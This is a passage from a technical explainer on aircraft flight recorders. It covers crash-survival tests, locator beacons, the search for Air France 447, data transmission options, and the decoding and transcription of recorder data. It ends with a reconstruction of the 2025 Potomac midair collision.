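| Penetration | A 227-kilogram weight falls 3 metres and strikes the unit through a steel pin 6.35 millimetres wide |
| Crushing | A force of 22.25 kilonewtons, about the weight of a large car, for five minutes |
| High-temperature fire | Flames at 1,100°C for 60 minutes |
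| Low-temperature fire | An oven at 260°C for ten hours |
| Sea water | A pressure of 60 megapascals, as at a depth of about 6,000 metres, and 30 days of immersion |

The shock figure is easier to picture as a change in speed. If the deceleration rises and falls like half a sine wave, that change is 2/π × peak deceleration × duration, or about 138 metres per second (268 knots). The unit would stop in about 45 centimetres.

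An aircraft can hit the ground faster than that, but the structure ahead of a tail-mounted recorder crumples, so the recorder stops over a longer distance. The average deceleration from speed v over distance d is v²/2d. At 250 metres per second (486 knots) with ten metres of crumpling, the average is about 320 times the acceleration due to gravity, less than a tenth of the tested peak. The greater danger is a heavy or sharp piece of wreckage hitting the unit directly, so there are separate tests for penetration and crushing.

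The two fire tests differ because insulation only delays heat. In an hour of fierce flame, the shell glows while the chips stay much cooler. In a smouldering fire that lasts all night, heat soaks through until the chips reach the temperature outside. At 260°C, ordinary solder melts, so the unit may never work again, but it can still pass if technicians can recover the data from the chips.

Some crashes have still been too severe for a recorder to survive intact. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 with a combined recorder at each end, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025. India's investigators reported that the rear recorder was too badly damaged to download by normal means, and that they found extensive damage to its memory when they opened it. They recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of sound from the forward one. The tail is normally the safer place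 for a recorder, so this crash is a good argument for carrying two complete recorders far apart.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 went well beyond the test conditions. Searchers never found the recorders from the two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center, where the towers collapsed and the debris burned for weeks. At the Pentagon, fire ruined the CVR of American Airlines flight 77, but investigators could read its FDR.

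A strong memory unit can also come loose from the recorder. After an Asiana Airlines 747 freighter caught fire and crashed into the sea off Jeju in 2011, searchers recovered the body of its FDR but never found the memory unit, which held the data.

### Locator beacons

A recorder's locator beacon starts when water touches it. It sends a short pulse about once a second at 37.5 kilohertz, which is too high for people to hear. The range is usually about two kilometres, though noise, terrain and layers of warmer and colder water can change it considerably.

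The range is short because sea water absorbs high-pitched sound quickly. At 37.5 kilohertz it absorbs about 10 decibels per kilometre, or nine-tenths of the sound's power, and the sound also weakens as it spreads out. At 8.8 kilohertz it absorbs only about 1 decibel per kilometre, or a fifth of the power. For this reason, ICAO has since 2018 required large airliners on long flights over water to carry a second kind of beacon that pulses at 8.8 kilohertz and can be heard from roughly ten kilometres away or more. This beacon is attached to the airframe, so searchers can use it to find the main wreckage and then use the recorders' own beacons to find the recorders.

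Batteries in recorder beacons used to last 30 days. Since 2018, ICAO has required them to last at least 90 days, but the 8.8-kilohertz beacon still has to last only 30.

A longer beacon battery life doesn't help if the beacon breaks off the memory unit. When Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashed into the Java Sea in January 2021, the CVR's memory unit separated from both the beacon and the rest of the recorder. The water was shallow and searchers knew where the wreck lay, but they needed 80 days and a suction dredger to find the unit in the mud.

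### The search for Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, after its airspeed readings failed and the crew lost control. No radar covered the area. The aircraft had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes, and the last position report arrived about four minutes before the crash. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, calculated that the wreck could be up to 40 nautical miles from that position, which meant it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres. The seabed there was mountainous and up to about 4,000 metres deep.

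A ship on the surface was unlikely to detect a beacon at that depth, so searchers had to tow hydrophones, or underwater microphones, far below their ships. A hydrophone towed 900 metres above the seabed, with a detection range of two kilometres, would cover a strip about 3.6 kilometres wide. At three knots, one ship would need about 36 days of non-stop towing to cover the whole circle. The beacon batteries lasted 30 days, and the two ships with towed hydrophones did not start until 10 June.

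Searchers heard no beacon, so they turned to sonar, which maps the seabed using echoes and doesn't need a working beacon. A sonar search in the summer of 2009 failed, as did a much larger one in the spring of 2010. The second search lost time when the French navy reanalysed recordings from a submarine and believed it had picked out a beacon. Ships moved to the area but found no wreckage.

The BEA then asked Metron, an American company, to estimate the most likely location of the wreck. Lawrence Stone and colleagues at Metron used Bayes' rule, which updates a probability with new evidence. They began with a probability map based on the aircraft's last known position, earlier crashes that followed a loss of control, and the drift of floating debris. They then lowered the probability of each area already searched, according to how likely the search was to have found the wreck if it was there.

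The result depended heavily on whether the beacons had worked. If an area had a 50 percent chance of containing the wreck, and the hydrophones had a 77 percent chance of detecting it there, a silent pass would lower the probability to (0.5 × 0.23) / (0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5), or about 19 percent. If both beacons were dead, a silent pass would give no information and the probability would stay at 50 percent. When Stone and colleagues assumed that both beacons had failed, the most likely area moved back to the middle of the circle, where the hydrophones had already passed.

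A new expedition began there in late March 2011 with three robotic submarines carrying sonar. After about a week, it found the wreck at a depth of about 3,900 metres, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position and within the central 3 percent of the original circle. The towed hydrophones had passed close enough in June 2009 to detect a working beacon, so the beacons had probably failed, in which case longer-lasting batteries would not have helped.

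A remotely operated vehicle raised the FDR's memory unit on 1 May 2011 and the CVR the next day. Both had spent 23 months at about two-thirds of the pressure used in the ED-112A test, in which the longest immersion is 30 days. The BEA's technicians cleaned and dried the circuit boards, and within days they had the complete flight data and two hours of cockpit sound. The protected memory had preserved the recordings, but nobody could use them for almost two years, and the searches had cost roughly €30 million.

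### Recorders that eject and float

An ejectable recorder is one way to avoid a search of the seabed. Its memory and a radio beacon sit in a light, buoyant panel on the outside of the tail. When sensors detect that the structure is breaking up or under water, a mechanism releases the panel. The airflow carries it clear of the crash, and it floats and sends a distress signal to satellites. Some military aircraft, including versions of the F/A-18 fighter, carry such recorders. In 2017, Airbus announced plans to fit its long-range airliners with an ejectable recorder alongside a fixed one.

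The mechanism has to eject the panel before the destruction reaches the tail. In a nose-first crash at 250 metres per second, the destruction would travel the length of a 60-metre fuselage in about a quarter of a second. If flight 447's recorder had been ejected, searchers would probably have had both the data and a position within days. The recorder would have drifted, but they could have followed its distress signal.

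The main objection is that the panel may come off when nothing is wrong. Suppose 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, and a false release happens once in ten million flight hours. Three panels a year would fall off aircraft in normal flight, perhaps over cities or into the path of another aircraft. Airlines would also have to maintain the release mechanism on every aircraft for the sake of a few accidents in deep or remote water. An ejectable recorder also needs electricity, so one on flight 2216 without a backup supply would have stopped at 08:58:50 too.

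### Sending the data by satellite

The other way to avoid the search is to transmit the data before the crash. The amount of data is small by modern standards. A modern FDR records 1,024 twelve-bit words a second, or about 12.3 kilobits. Ten thousand aircraft in the air at once would together send about 123 megabits a second. A single airliner's modern satellite internet connection may have that much capacity, though most of it is for data sent to the aircraft rather than from it.

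Cockpit sound needs much more bandwidth. Four uncompressed channels take about 1 megabit a second per aircraft, or 10 gigabits a second for the same 10,000 aircraft. Compression could reduce this by a factor of ten or more, but it might remove faint background sounds that investigators might want.

Cost is still an objection to continuous transmission, though a weaker one than it used to be. An hour of flight data takes up about 5.5 megabytes. At an assumed price of one dollar per megabyte, sending data from 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would cost about $166 million a year, not counting equipment or certification. That would pay for several searches like the one for flight 447 every year, and searches on that scale are rare. The case for continuous transmission is therefore weak if its only purpose is to replace lost recorders. The case is stronger if airlines also use the data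 for maintenance or already pay for a connection with spare capacity.

Airlines can reduce transmission costs by sending data only when software detects trouble, such as a stall warning, an extreme bank angle or a very rapid descent. The aircraft can also store the last few minutes of data in a buffer and send those. Five minutes of flight data is about 3.7 megabits, which a link of one megabit a second could send in less than four seconds. On flight 447, more than four minutes passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact, so there would have been plenty of time to send the data.

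Choosing the thresholds is difficult. If they are too sensitive, ordinary turbulence sets off false alarms, and if they are too strict, the warning comes too late. A bomb or a sudden break-up may give no usable warning. Continuous transmission works better in those cases because the data up to the last second or so is already on the ground.

Security is a more awkward problem for sound than for flight data. Encryption can stop outsiders from reading a transmission, but someone still has to store the data and control the keys. A recording now kept only in the recorder would also be on a server, possibly in a country with different laws on who may listen to it. Engineers must also stop attackers from using the link to reach the aircraft's controls. Hardware that lets data flow only outwards from the flight systems removes much of that risk.

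The link may also fail during the manoeuvres that investigators want to study. The antenna is usually on top of the fuselage, so if the satellite is 30 degrees above the horizon to the left and the aircraft banks 60 degrees to the right, the fuselage blocks the signal. Networks with many satellites reduce the problem, since another may be in view, and a buffer can fill short gaps if the link returns before impact. Flight 447 is somewhat reassuring because it sent 24 automatic maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes, the final one about two seconds before the recordings ended, even though the aircraft was stalled and rolling from side to side. But those messages were short, and the link would be harder to maintain if an aircraft were upside down or spinning quickly.

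A power failure is worse for transmission, because the transmitter needs electricity too. Flight 2216's ADS-B broadcasts stopped when its recorders did, and a satellite link on the same supply would probably have stopped then as well. Continuous transmission would have given investigators the same data they recovered from the recorders, but sooner.

### What the international rules require

After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014, ICAO added two requirements to Annex 6, its standards for operating aircraft. One covers only position and requires airliners above 27,000 kilograms built since January 2024 to automatically send enough information to fix their position at least once a minute when in distress. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles in a minute, so the search circle would be one twenty-fifth the area of the one for flight 447.

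Under the other requirement, aircraft above 27,000 kilograms that may carry more than 19 passengers must have an approved means of recovering flight recorder data and making it available "in a timely manner". ICAO doesn't specify a number of hours or a method, so a manufacturer can choose an ejectable recorder, satellite transmission or a combination. The national authority that approves the choice must consider how reliably the chosen method would recover both the sound and the flight data.

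This requirement applies only to designs whose manufacturers sought certification on or after 1 January 2021. Airlines can still take delivery of older designs without it, such as the A320 family, the 787 and the 737-800's successors, and those aircraft will fly for decades. If one of them sinks in deep water, investigators will still depend mainly on a steel-cased memory unit and a beacon, though they should have a better idea of where to search than investigators had in 2009.

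## Reading out and decoding the data and the cockpit sound

If a technician in the laboratory applies power to a recorder's damp or cracked circuit board, a short circuit may destroy memory chips that survived the crash. Technicians therefore inspect the recorder first and choose the least invasive readout method that will work.

### Getting the data out of the memory

Technicians need only the manufacturer's cable and software to copy the memory of an undamaged recorder and decompress the data if necessary. If the recorder is damaged, they remove the memory unit, clean and dry it, repair its connectors and mount it on an undamaged recorder of the same model, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). If the memory unit is badly damaged, they may have to remove the chips and read them one at a time. CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, considers airlines'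 usual replay equipment inadequate for investigations, partly because damaged recorders need special techniques.

India's investigators used the second method on the forward recorder of Air India flight 171. Its memory unit was in good condition, and on 24 June 2025 they mounted it on an identical recorder, known as a "golden chassis", and downloaded the data, as The Week (2025) reported. The NTSB had supplied the chassis and the cables, according to the Deccan Herald.

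A recorder found in water has to stay in water until it reaches the laboratory. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) tells staff to pack it in fresh water, because drying leaves salt and minerals on the circuits and air speeds up corrosion. After the Washington collision in January 2025, technicians soaked the airliner's CVR overnight in purified water and then dried it in a vacuum oven, where water evaporates at a lower temperature. They checked the electrical connections before trying a download, according to The Washington Times (2025). Water had also entered the helicopter's combined recorder, which went through the same process, an NTSB official said in a briefing transcribed in Rev's *D.C. Crash Update*.

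Work on individual chips is riskier. The BEA's *Extraction* describes how technicians assess the risks, then unsolder the memory at a controlled temperature, since too much heat can erase data. They read the contents with equipment built for investigations. If connections inside the component have broken, they expose the chip and recreate the connections at a test station. The data may still be out of order. If a recorder stored alternate bytes on two chips, for example, copying one chip after the other would scramble them, so technicians need the manufacturer's information to reassemble the data.

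Few countries have a laboratory that can do this, but a country can use another country's and still run its own investigation. After an EgyptAir Airbus A320 crashed in the Mediterranean in 2016, the BEA repaired the FDR's circuit boards in Paris and checked that they held data. FlightGlobal reported that the recorders were then due to return to Cairo for analysis.

Agencies differ on who attends the download. At the NTSB, a recorder specialist normally downloads the data without the rest of the investigation group. According to NYCAviation, the BEA filmed all its work on the Air France flight 447 recorders and did it in front of investigators from Germany, the United States and Brazil, French judicial police and a court expert. Witnesses and film make it harder to claim later that someone altered the data, which matters when a court may also use it.

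The NTSB's specialist copies the whole sound recording, without filters or changes, before anyone listens to it. Most later work uses the copy. To verify a digital copy, technicians can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from every bit, for both the original and the copy. If the checksums differ, the copy does not match the original. If a chip is damaged, they can also read its memory twice and compare the results, since a failing chip may return different bits each time.

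### Turning bits into measurements

Each second of flight data fills a subframe of 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 twelve-bit words, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023). Four subframes make a frame. At 64 words a second, the recorder stores 768 bits a second.

Decoding software must first find where each word begins. The first word of every subframe is a fixed pattern called a synchronisation word, which for the first subframe is 001001000111. The same pattern can turn up by chance. In random data, it would start at one in every 4,096 positions, or about once every five seconds at this rate. The software therefore checks that the next subframe's pattern starts exactly 64 words later.

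If a single bit is missing, every later word in the subframe shifts by one place. The word 010000000000, which is 1,024, then becomes 2,048 or 2,049, depending on the first bit of the next word. The error lasts until the software finds the next synchronisation word. Most recordings also include a counter that goes up by one with each four-second frame, so analysts can measure longer gaps. If the counter jumps from 1,200 to 1,215, 14 frames, or 56 seconds of flight, are missing.

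Analysts then use the data frame layout to interpret each word. Suppose the layout assigns one word to magnetic heading and uses all twelve of its bits. Twelve bits can represent 4,096 values, so each step is 360 / 4,096, or about 0.088 degrees. A count of 1,024 is therefore 90 degrees, or east.

Another aircraft may store heading differently. In the CAA's sample layout, heading uses eleven of the word's twelve bits, and the last bit shows whether the reading is valid. Analysts multiply the eleven-bit count by 0.1758 and subtract 180 to get the heading in degrees. The table applies four layouts to the same word, 010000000001, which is 1,025 in decimal. The airspeed conversion comes from the BEA's 2005 study *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, and the acceleration conversion comes from the CAA.

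| Layout | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, twelve bits | 1,025 × 360 / 4,096 | 90 degrees |
| Heading, eleven bits and an offset | 512 × 0.1758 − 180 | −90 degrees, which is 270 |
| Airspeed, twelve bits | 1,025 × 0.25006 | 256 knots |
| Vertical acceleration, twelve bits and an offset | 1,025 × 0.002289 − 3.375 | −1.03 g |

An analyst would soon notice if the last result were wrong, because it would mean that passengers had been pressed against their seat belts as if the aircraft were upside down. The reversed heading is harder to spot. An aircraft taking off to the east on runway 09 would appear to take off to the west on runway 27, which is the same strip of tarmac in the other direction. Both headings match a runway, so the analyst also needs the ADS-B track or the controller's clearance to detect the error.

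Small scale errors are harder to notice than large ones. If an analyst used a factor of 0.5 for the twelve-bit airspeed, a touchdown at 140 knots would appear as 280 knots, which is impossible. If the factor were only 5 percent too high, the same touchdown would appear as 147 knots, which is plausible. Comparing the airspeed with the ADS-B groundspeed and the reported wind might reveal the smaller error if the wind measurement was accurate enough.

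Some parameters, such as altitude, need more than one word. A single twelve-bit word covering 65,536 feet would record altitude only in 16-foot steps. The CAA's example uses a fine word with two-foot steps that returns to zero every 4,096 feet, and a coarse word that counts the 4,096-foot blocks. At 10,000 feet, the coarse value is 8,192 feet and the fine value is 2,832 feet. The analyst adds the two and subtracts an offset of 1,024 feet to get the altitude.

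The FDR stores the fine word every second but the coarse word every four seconds. When the aircraft climbs into a new block, the fine word can return to zero a few seconds before the coarse word updates. Adding the two words would then show a sudden drop of about 4,096 feet. Both words include the bit worth 2,048 feet, so software can detect and correct the mismatch.

Slowly changing parameters, such as the date and the aircraft's weight, can share a word, with each recorded in turn. In the CAA's example, the cycle has 16 positions and each parameter appears once every 64 seconds. An analyst who finds the right word but the wrong position in the cycle could mistake the date for the weight. Switches need only one bit each, but aircraft systems often combine several bits into a code. Four bits can represent 16 autopilot modes, and analysts can't identify the mode without the table of codes.

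### Missing and wrong documents

Airlines can't always supply the right layout, as several investigations in the BEA's study showed. In one from 2000, a foreign airline could not provide any layout for an aircraft involved in an event in France. Investigators obtained a list of the parameters and their positions but no conversion equations, so they couldn't analyse the data. In another that year, a maintenance company supplied documents with errors, including reversed signs, which delayed the analysis.

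In 2001, the BEA had to wait for the documents it needed to decode an FDR because the only person at the French airline with access to them was on holiday. Ten days after the FDR arrived, that person returned and sent the BEA a document that also lacked conversion equations. The company that analysed the airline's flight data had never received a layout either. It had been using a standard one for similar aircraft, which it said gave "good-enough results for most parameters".

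The aircraft manufacturer's original layout is only a partial substitute because airlines modify their recording systems. In another 2001 case, an airline had changed its system without keeping a reliable list of the changes. Investigators needed several months to validate the key parameters, and ran tests on similar aircraft and test benches.

A wrong conversion equation can be more harmful than a missing one because nobody knows there is a problem. Over one summer, engines of one type at a French airline repeatedly exceeded their maximum exhaust temperature, but the airline's routine analysis of flight data never found a case. Someone noticed by chance that recorded temperatures at take-off were around 700°C, when they should have been about 950°C. The BEA traced the difference to an error in the conversion equation. Each recorded value was plausible for an engine, so a simple search for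 impossible values would have missed the error.

Eleven of the 20 French airlines that the BEA surveyed had complete layouts for their fleets. The figures are old, but the problem persisted in 2023, when the CAA warned that airlines had treated receiving a readout report as proof that the recording system worked, even when the report indicated faults.

### Checking whether a parameter is right

Data decoded with the correct layout can still be wrong if the sensor, the wiring or the unit that collects the readings is faulty. Analysts can start by checking a known value. A parked aircraft should show a vertical acceleration of 1 g, which is a count of 1,911 under the CAA's conversion. If the analyst forgot to subtract the offset of 3.375, the same count would convert to almost 4.4 g.

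Analysts can also check the data using earlier flights on the same recording, where each parameter should behave as expected. In a 2001 investigation, the BEA plotted the left aileron's position against bank angle and heading during an uneventful part of a flight. The aileron readings did not fit the other two, but analysts couldn't tell whether another parameter had taken their place or the recording itself was faulty.

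This check can't validate a fire or stall warning that never came on during those flights. To test one, engineers have to send a false signal through the system and see whether the FDR records it. An error present on every flight may also look normal.

Analysts can check the data more independently by using the physical relationships between parameters. In a steady, balanced turn, the rate of turn is g × tan(bank angle) / true airspeed. At a bank of 25 degrees and 250 knots, the heading should change by about two degrees a second. If it changes by only one degree a second, the bank, the speed or the heading is probably wrong. Analysts can also use this relationship to estimate a missing scale factor if the other two parameters are reliable.

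Even a working parameter has some error. In the BEA's sample calibration, engineers moved an aileron to 15 degrees and the system recorded 13.4 degrees, within the allowed error of two degrees. That limit is too loose for an investigator who needs to know whether a control moved by one degree. None of the 20 airlines in the survey calibrated the whole path from sensor to recorder.

The recorder and the cockpit instruments may also use different sensors, so the FDR doesn't necessarily show what the pilots saw. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found that the helicopter's recorded pressure altitude was invalid. According to FlightGlobal, Sean Payne of the NTSB called it "bad data" and said investigators had to find out whether the problem affected other systems besides the FDR. The NTSB later said that the FDR showed the helicopter 80 to 100 feet higher than the barometric altimeter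 the pilots relied on. Newsday reported that the agency flew three other helicopters from the same unit over the area and found similar discrepancies. If investigators had dismissed the bad data as a recorder fault, they might have missed a problem with the altimeters.

### Agreeing on a transcript

In the United States, an NTSB recorder specialist leads the group that transcribes the cockpit sound. The NTSB must invite the FAA to join, and usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The group should include a pilot qualified on the aircraft type, and often someone who knows the crew's voices. The pilots involved in the accident can't be members.

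The members first listen to the whole recording without stopping and then transcribe the agreed part, which can take several days. They try to reach consensus, but if they disagree about a sound, the transcript may include both versions. Two NTSB directors decide whether to keep them. Surviving pilots may listen afterwards and comment, but the NTSB puts any comments in an accompanying report and leaves the transcript unchanged.

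In NTSB transcripts, an asterisk replaces a word nobody could make out. Round brackets enclose words the group thinks it heard but isn't sure about, so a quotation that drops them makes those words look certain. Square brackets contain explanations the group added.

The handbook grades recordings as excellent, good, fair, poor or unusable. An excellent recording may have only one or two unintelligible words, while a good one may have several unintelligible words or phrases. The NTSB described the Miami recording as "good quality", so its transcript may have some gaps if the agency was using the handbook's scale. Radio calls and loud cockpit noise often mask conversation, but a word lost on one channel may be clear on another.

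People may also hear a word because they expect it. In an experiment published in 1970, the American psychologist Richard Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough, and 19 of 20 listeners reported that no speech sound was missing. They heard the complete word because the rest of the sentence led them to expect it.

About two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller radioed the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. The helicopter's CVR recorded the message without that word, which the NTSB (2026) attributed to poor radio reception. A transcriber who knew what the controller had said might easily have added the word, and the transcript would then have wrongly shown the crew receiving the full message.

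Having each listener write a separate transcript before any discussion would help expose such errors. The NTSB lets members listen only as a group. This protects the crew's privacy, but a confident member could influence the others before they have decided what they heard. Even an accurate transcript can't settle what the crew meant by their words.

Clicks and thumps are more ambiguous than speech. The NTSB's transcribers describe a recognisable noise as a "sound similar to" its likely source. They may link the noise to a particular action only if they could identify it without the surrounding conversation. If a pilot calls for flaps and a click follows, the sequence alone does not show that someone moved the flap lever.

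Comparing a sound with one from another aircraft can provide better evidence. After an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators found that a click on the CVR matched the sound of the go-around switch, according to Informa Markets. Such a match is stronger evidence if investigators have also recorded the other switches within the pilots' reach and shown that they sound different.

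### Measuring engine speed from sound

Analysts can also plot a recording's frequencies against time in a spectrogram, which is brighter where the sound is stronger. Each passing blade of an engine fan produces a pulse of pressure, and these pulses make a tone that appears as a line. The tone's frequency is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per second. If a fan has 22 blades and produces a tone at 1,100 hertz, it turns 1,100 / 22 = 50 times a second, or 3,000 times a minute.

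Fans also produce harmonics, which are tones at whole-number multiples of the basic frequency, in this case 2,200 and 3,300 hertz. Harmonics are usually weaker than the basic tone but can be stronger. An analyst who mistook the 2,200-hertz tone for the basic one would calculate 6,000 revolutions a minute. Analysts therefore look for both the basic tone and its harmonics, and compare the calculated speed with the engine's normal range.

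Two engines at slightly different speeds produce two lines. If one fan turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute and the other at 3,030, their tones are 11 hertz apart. The analyst can distinguish the tones but can't tell from the frequencies alone which one comes from the left engine.

Analysts also have to trade precision against timing when they measure engine speed from sound. To separate tones two hertz apart, they need about half a second of sound. For a 22-blade fan, this measures the speed to within about five revolutions a minute if the speed is steady. But if a failing engine slows by 500 revolutions a minute every second, its tone moves by about 92 hertz in that half-second and blurs. A shorter sample would show the change more clearly but give a less precise speed.

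A CVR that samples sound 16,000 times a second can't record tones above 8,000 hertz. A compressor with 40 blades turning at 15,000 revolutions a minute produces a tone at 10,000 hertz, so the analyst would have to use other sounds from the engine.

The same methods can show how fast an aircraft moved along a runway. If the lights are 50 feet apart and the nose wheel thumps over one every quarter of a second, the aircraft is travelling at 200 feet a second, or about 118 knots. Such evidence is especially useful when there is no FDR. A Learjet 60 that overran a runway in South Carolina in 2008 had none, so investigators used the frequencies in its cockpit recording.

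Spectrum analysis can also fail to identify a sound. UPS flight 2976 crashed after take-off from Louisville in November 2025, killing 15 people. Its CVR recorded a high-pitched ringing that began just after the nose lifted. According to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (May 2026), the NTSB made spectrograms to find the source but still didn't know what had caused the ringing. It had published the images, which were so detailed that one man with no background in audio used AI coding tools to reconstruct an approximation of the cockpit sound in about ten minutes.

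## Aligning the sources and reconstructing the flight

The FDR keeps time by counting frames of data and the CVR by counting samples of sound, and many recordings contain no time of day. Analysts have to align the two timelines to tell whether a pilot spoke before or after a control moved. They then add radar, ADS-B and other sources to work out where the aircraft was and how it moved.

### Putting the recordings on one timeline

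Analysts usually align the two recordings by the crew's radio transmissions, which both recorders capture. If both clocks run at steady rates, two transmissions are enough. Suppose the FDR shows key presses at 100.0 and 700.0 seconds, and the same presses appear on the CVR at 130.4 and 731.0. They are 600.0 seconds apart in data time and 600.6 in voice time, so the voice clock runs faster by a factor of 600.6 / 600.0, or 1.001. Multiplying 100.0 by 1.001 gives 100.1, which leaves 30.3 seconds to add:

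voice time = 1.001 × data time + 30.3 seconds

The small difference in rate adds up over a long recording. An analyst who used only the first press and added 30.4 seconds throughout would be off by 3.5 seconds after an hour.

A straight line can pass exactly through any two points, so it takes a third press to reveal any error left by fitting the line to these two. If the FDR shows a third press at 400.0 seconds, it should appear on the CVR at 430.7. If it appears at 430.9, the conversion is off by 0.2 seconds at that point. With many presses, analysts choose the line that leaves the smallest differences overall and state the remaining error as a range, such as plus or minus 0.2 seconds. With an error that large, they can't tell which of two events 0.1 seconds apart came first, however many decimal places the timeline has.

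The stated range applies only between the first and last shared events. If the first press was 0.1 seconds early and the last 0.1 seconds late, the error would grow to 0.3 seconds by 1,300 seconds in data time. A gap in either recording also breaks the line, so analysts have to align the stretches before and after it separately.

Many FDRs sample the transmit key only once a second, so a press can occur up to a second before its first "on" reading. Analysts can narrow the estimate by combining several presses. Suppose they know that the rate is 1.001. The FDR first shows one press at 170 seconds, so the pilot pressed the key between 169 and 170. If that transmission starts at 200.4 on the CVR, the number to add is between 30.2 and 31.2 seconds. Another press, between 300 and 301 on the FDR and at 330.7 on the CVR, puts the number between 29.4 and 30.4. Only values from 30.2 to 30.4 fit both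 presses.

Air traffic control recordings usually include the time of day. Once analysts find the same transmission on the tower recording and the CVR, they can put the cockpit recordings on clock time and compare them with radar.

### Checking that the motion is possible

The aligned measurements must also describe a physically possible movement, a requirement called kinematic consistency. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and velocity is the rate at which position changes, so the three have to agree. For example, if an aircraft moving at 70 metres a second slows by 2 metres a second every second, after ten seconds it should be moving at 50 metres a second and have covered 600 metres. If its ADS-B track for those ten seconds is 700 metres long, at least one of the measurements is wrong, or the analysts have aligned them badly.

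Analysts can calculate a flight path by adding up the recorded accelerations to get speed, then adding up the speeds to get position. Small sensor errors grow quickly in this calculation. A constant acceleration error a produces a speed error of a × t after t seconds and a position error of ½ × a × t². If an accelerometer has an uncorrected error of 0.01 g (about 0.098 metres per second squared) and reads too high, the calculated speed after 60 seconds is about 6 metres per second too high and the position is 177 metres too far ahead. After ten minutes, the position error is more than 17 kilometres.

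An error of 0.01 g is easy to make. An accelerometer also senses gravity, so analysts have to use the recorded pitch to subtract the part of gravity that acts along the aircraft's length. A pitch error of only 0.6 degrees introduces an error of this size.

Positions have the opposite weakness, as their errors matter most over short intervals. If two positions one second apart may each be wrong by 10 metres, a speed calculated from them may be wrong by 20 metres a second, but over several minutes a 10-metre error hardly matters. Analysts therefore use accelerations for the detail over a few seconds and known positions to stop the path from drifting.

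The pattern of a mismatch can also show its cause. Suppose a calculated path ends 177 metres too far ahead after a minute. If a constant accelerometer error caused this, the final speed would also be about 6 metres a second too high. If the final speed is only 3 metres a second too high, the analysts more likely started the calculation with the wrong speed, since an extra 3 metres a second adds about 180 metres over 60 seconds.

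Agreement between measurements is stronger evidence when they come from separate sensors. A speed and a position from the same satellite navigation unit may share an error and still agree.

### Testing an explanation by simulation

A consistent flight path shows how the aircraft moved but may not show why. Analysts can test an explanation by using a computer model of the aircraft to simulate the flight it implies, as the NTSB did in the 737 rudder cases. They can then compare the simulation with the recorded data. They should decide beforehand how close the match has to be, based on sensor errors and sampling rates. Otherwise they may accept a poor match because they favour the explanation.

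A clear mismatch is good evidence against an explanation if the model is reliable. But manufacturers build their models from wind-tunnel and flight tests, which seldom cover deep stalls or spins, so the model may be wrong in those conditions.

A close match is weaker evidence, because different causes can produce the same motion. Suppose a 100-tonne aircraft slows on a runway by 2 metres a second every second. The total force slowing it must be 200 kilonewtons. The brakes might supply 150 and the thrust reversers and air resistance 50, or the brakes 120 and the rest 80. Both versions match the recorded speed, so even perfect speed data would not distinguish them. Analysts would need another measurement, such as brake pressure.

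The more inputs analysts can adjust in a simulation, the less its match with the recorded data proves. If they can choose a different wind for every second, they can make many wrong explanations fit. To guard against this, they can adjust the model using the first part of the flight and check whether it predicts the rest. They can also simulate the rival explanations and look for a parameter that differs between them. Sometimes no recorded parameter separates the explanations, as in the Eastwind rudder incident, and analysts need other evidence.

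### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. PSA Airlines was operating the jet as American Airlines flight 5342. The jet's crew had been approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked them to circle to runway 33. This took them across Route 4, a helicopter route along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet in that area.

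The jet's flight was easier to reconstruct because the jet broadcast its position by ADS-B and its FDR worked normally. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its combined recorder held more than 13 hours of flight data but was not designed to store position or time of day. The recorder was supposed to store presses of the transmit key, but that data was missing, so investigators could not align the sources using the normal method.

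Investigators instead used the collision to align the clocks. The helicopter's rotor speed and acceleration changed sharply at impact, and they matched that moment to the impact recorded by the jet's FDR at 20:47:59. A single event shows the difference between two clocks but not their relative rate. That was probably good enough here, because even if the helicopter's clock ran 0.1 percent fast, as in the earlier example, the error two minutes before the collision would be only about 0.1 seconds.

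The controller transmitted to helicopters and airliners at the same time on separate frequencies, so both CVRs captured his words. The tower's recording had a time code, which the NTSB used to line up all three recordings in a combined transcript. People marked the start of each transmission by hand, so some of the times may be off by a few tenths of a second.

Investigators combined the helicopter's flight data with radar to trace its path. In one part of the study, the radar data was updated only every 4.7 seconds, and a helicopter flying at 74 knots covers almost 600 feet in that time. The NTSB estimated each aircraft's position at one-second intervals and called the result "truth data". The name is misleading because, according to a footnote in the report, the points are best estimates and not always direct measurements.

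The table shows how the sources fit together. The heights are from the aircraft's radio altimeters.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet | Tower recording and helicopter CVR |
| 26 | Conflict alert starts in the tower | Radar data |
| 20 | Controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the jet | Tower recording and jet's CVR |
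| 19 | Jet's crew get an automated traffic alert | Jet's FDR and CVR |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet | Tower recording and helicopter CVR |
| 15 | Helicopter's instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight, at 281 feet | Helicopter CVR and flight data |
| 6 | Jet levels its wings at 341 feet; helicopter is at 266 feet | Flight data from both aircraft |
| 1.3 | Jet's control column starts to move back | Jet's FDR |

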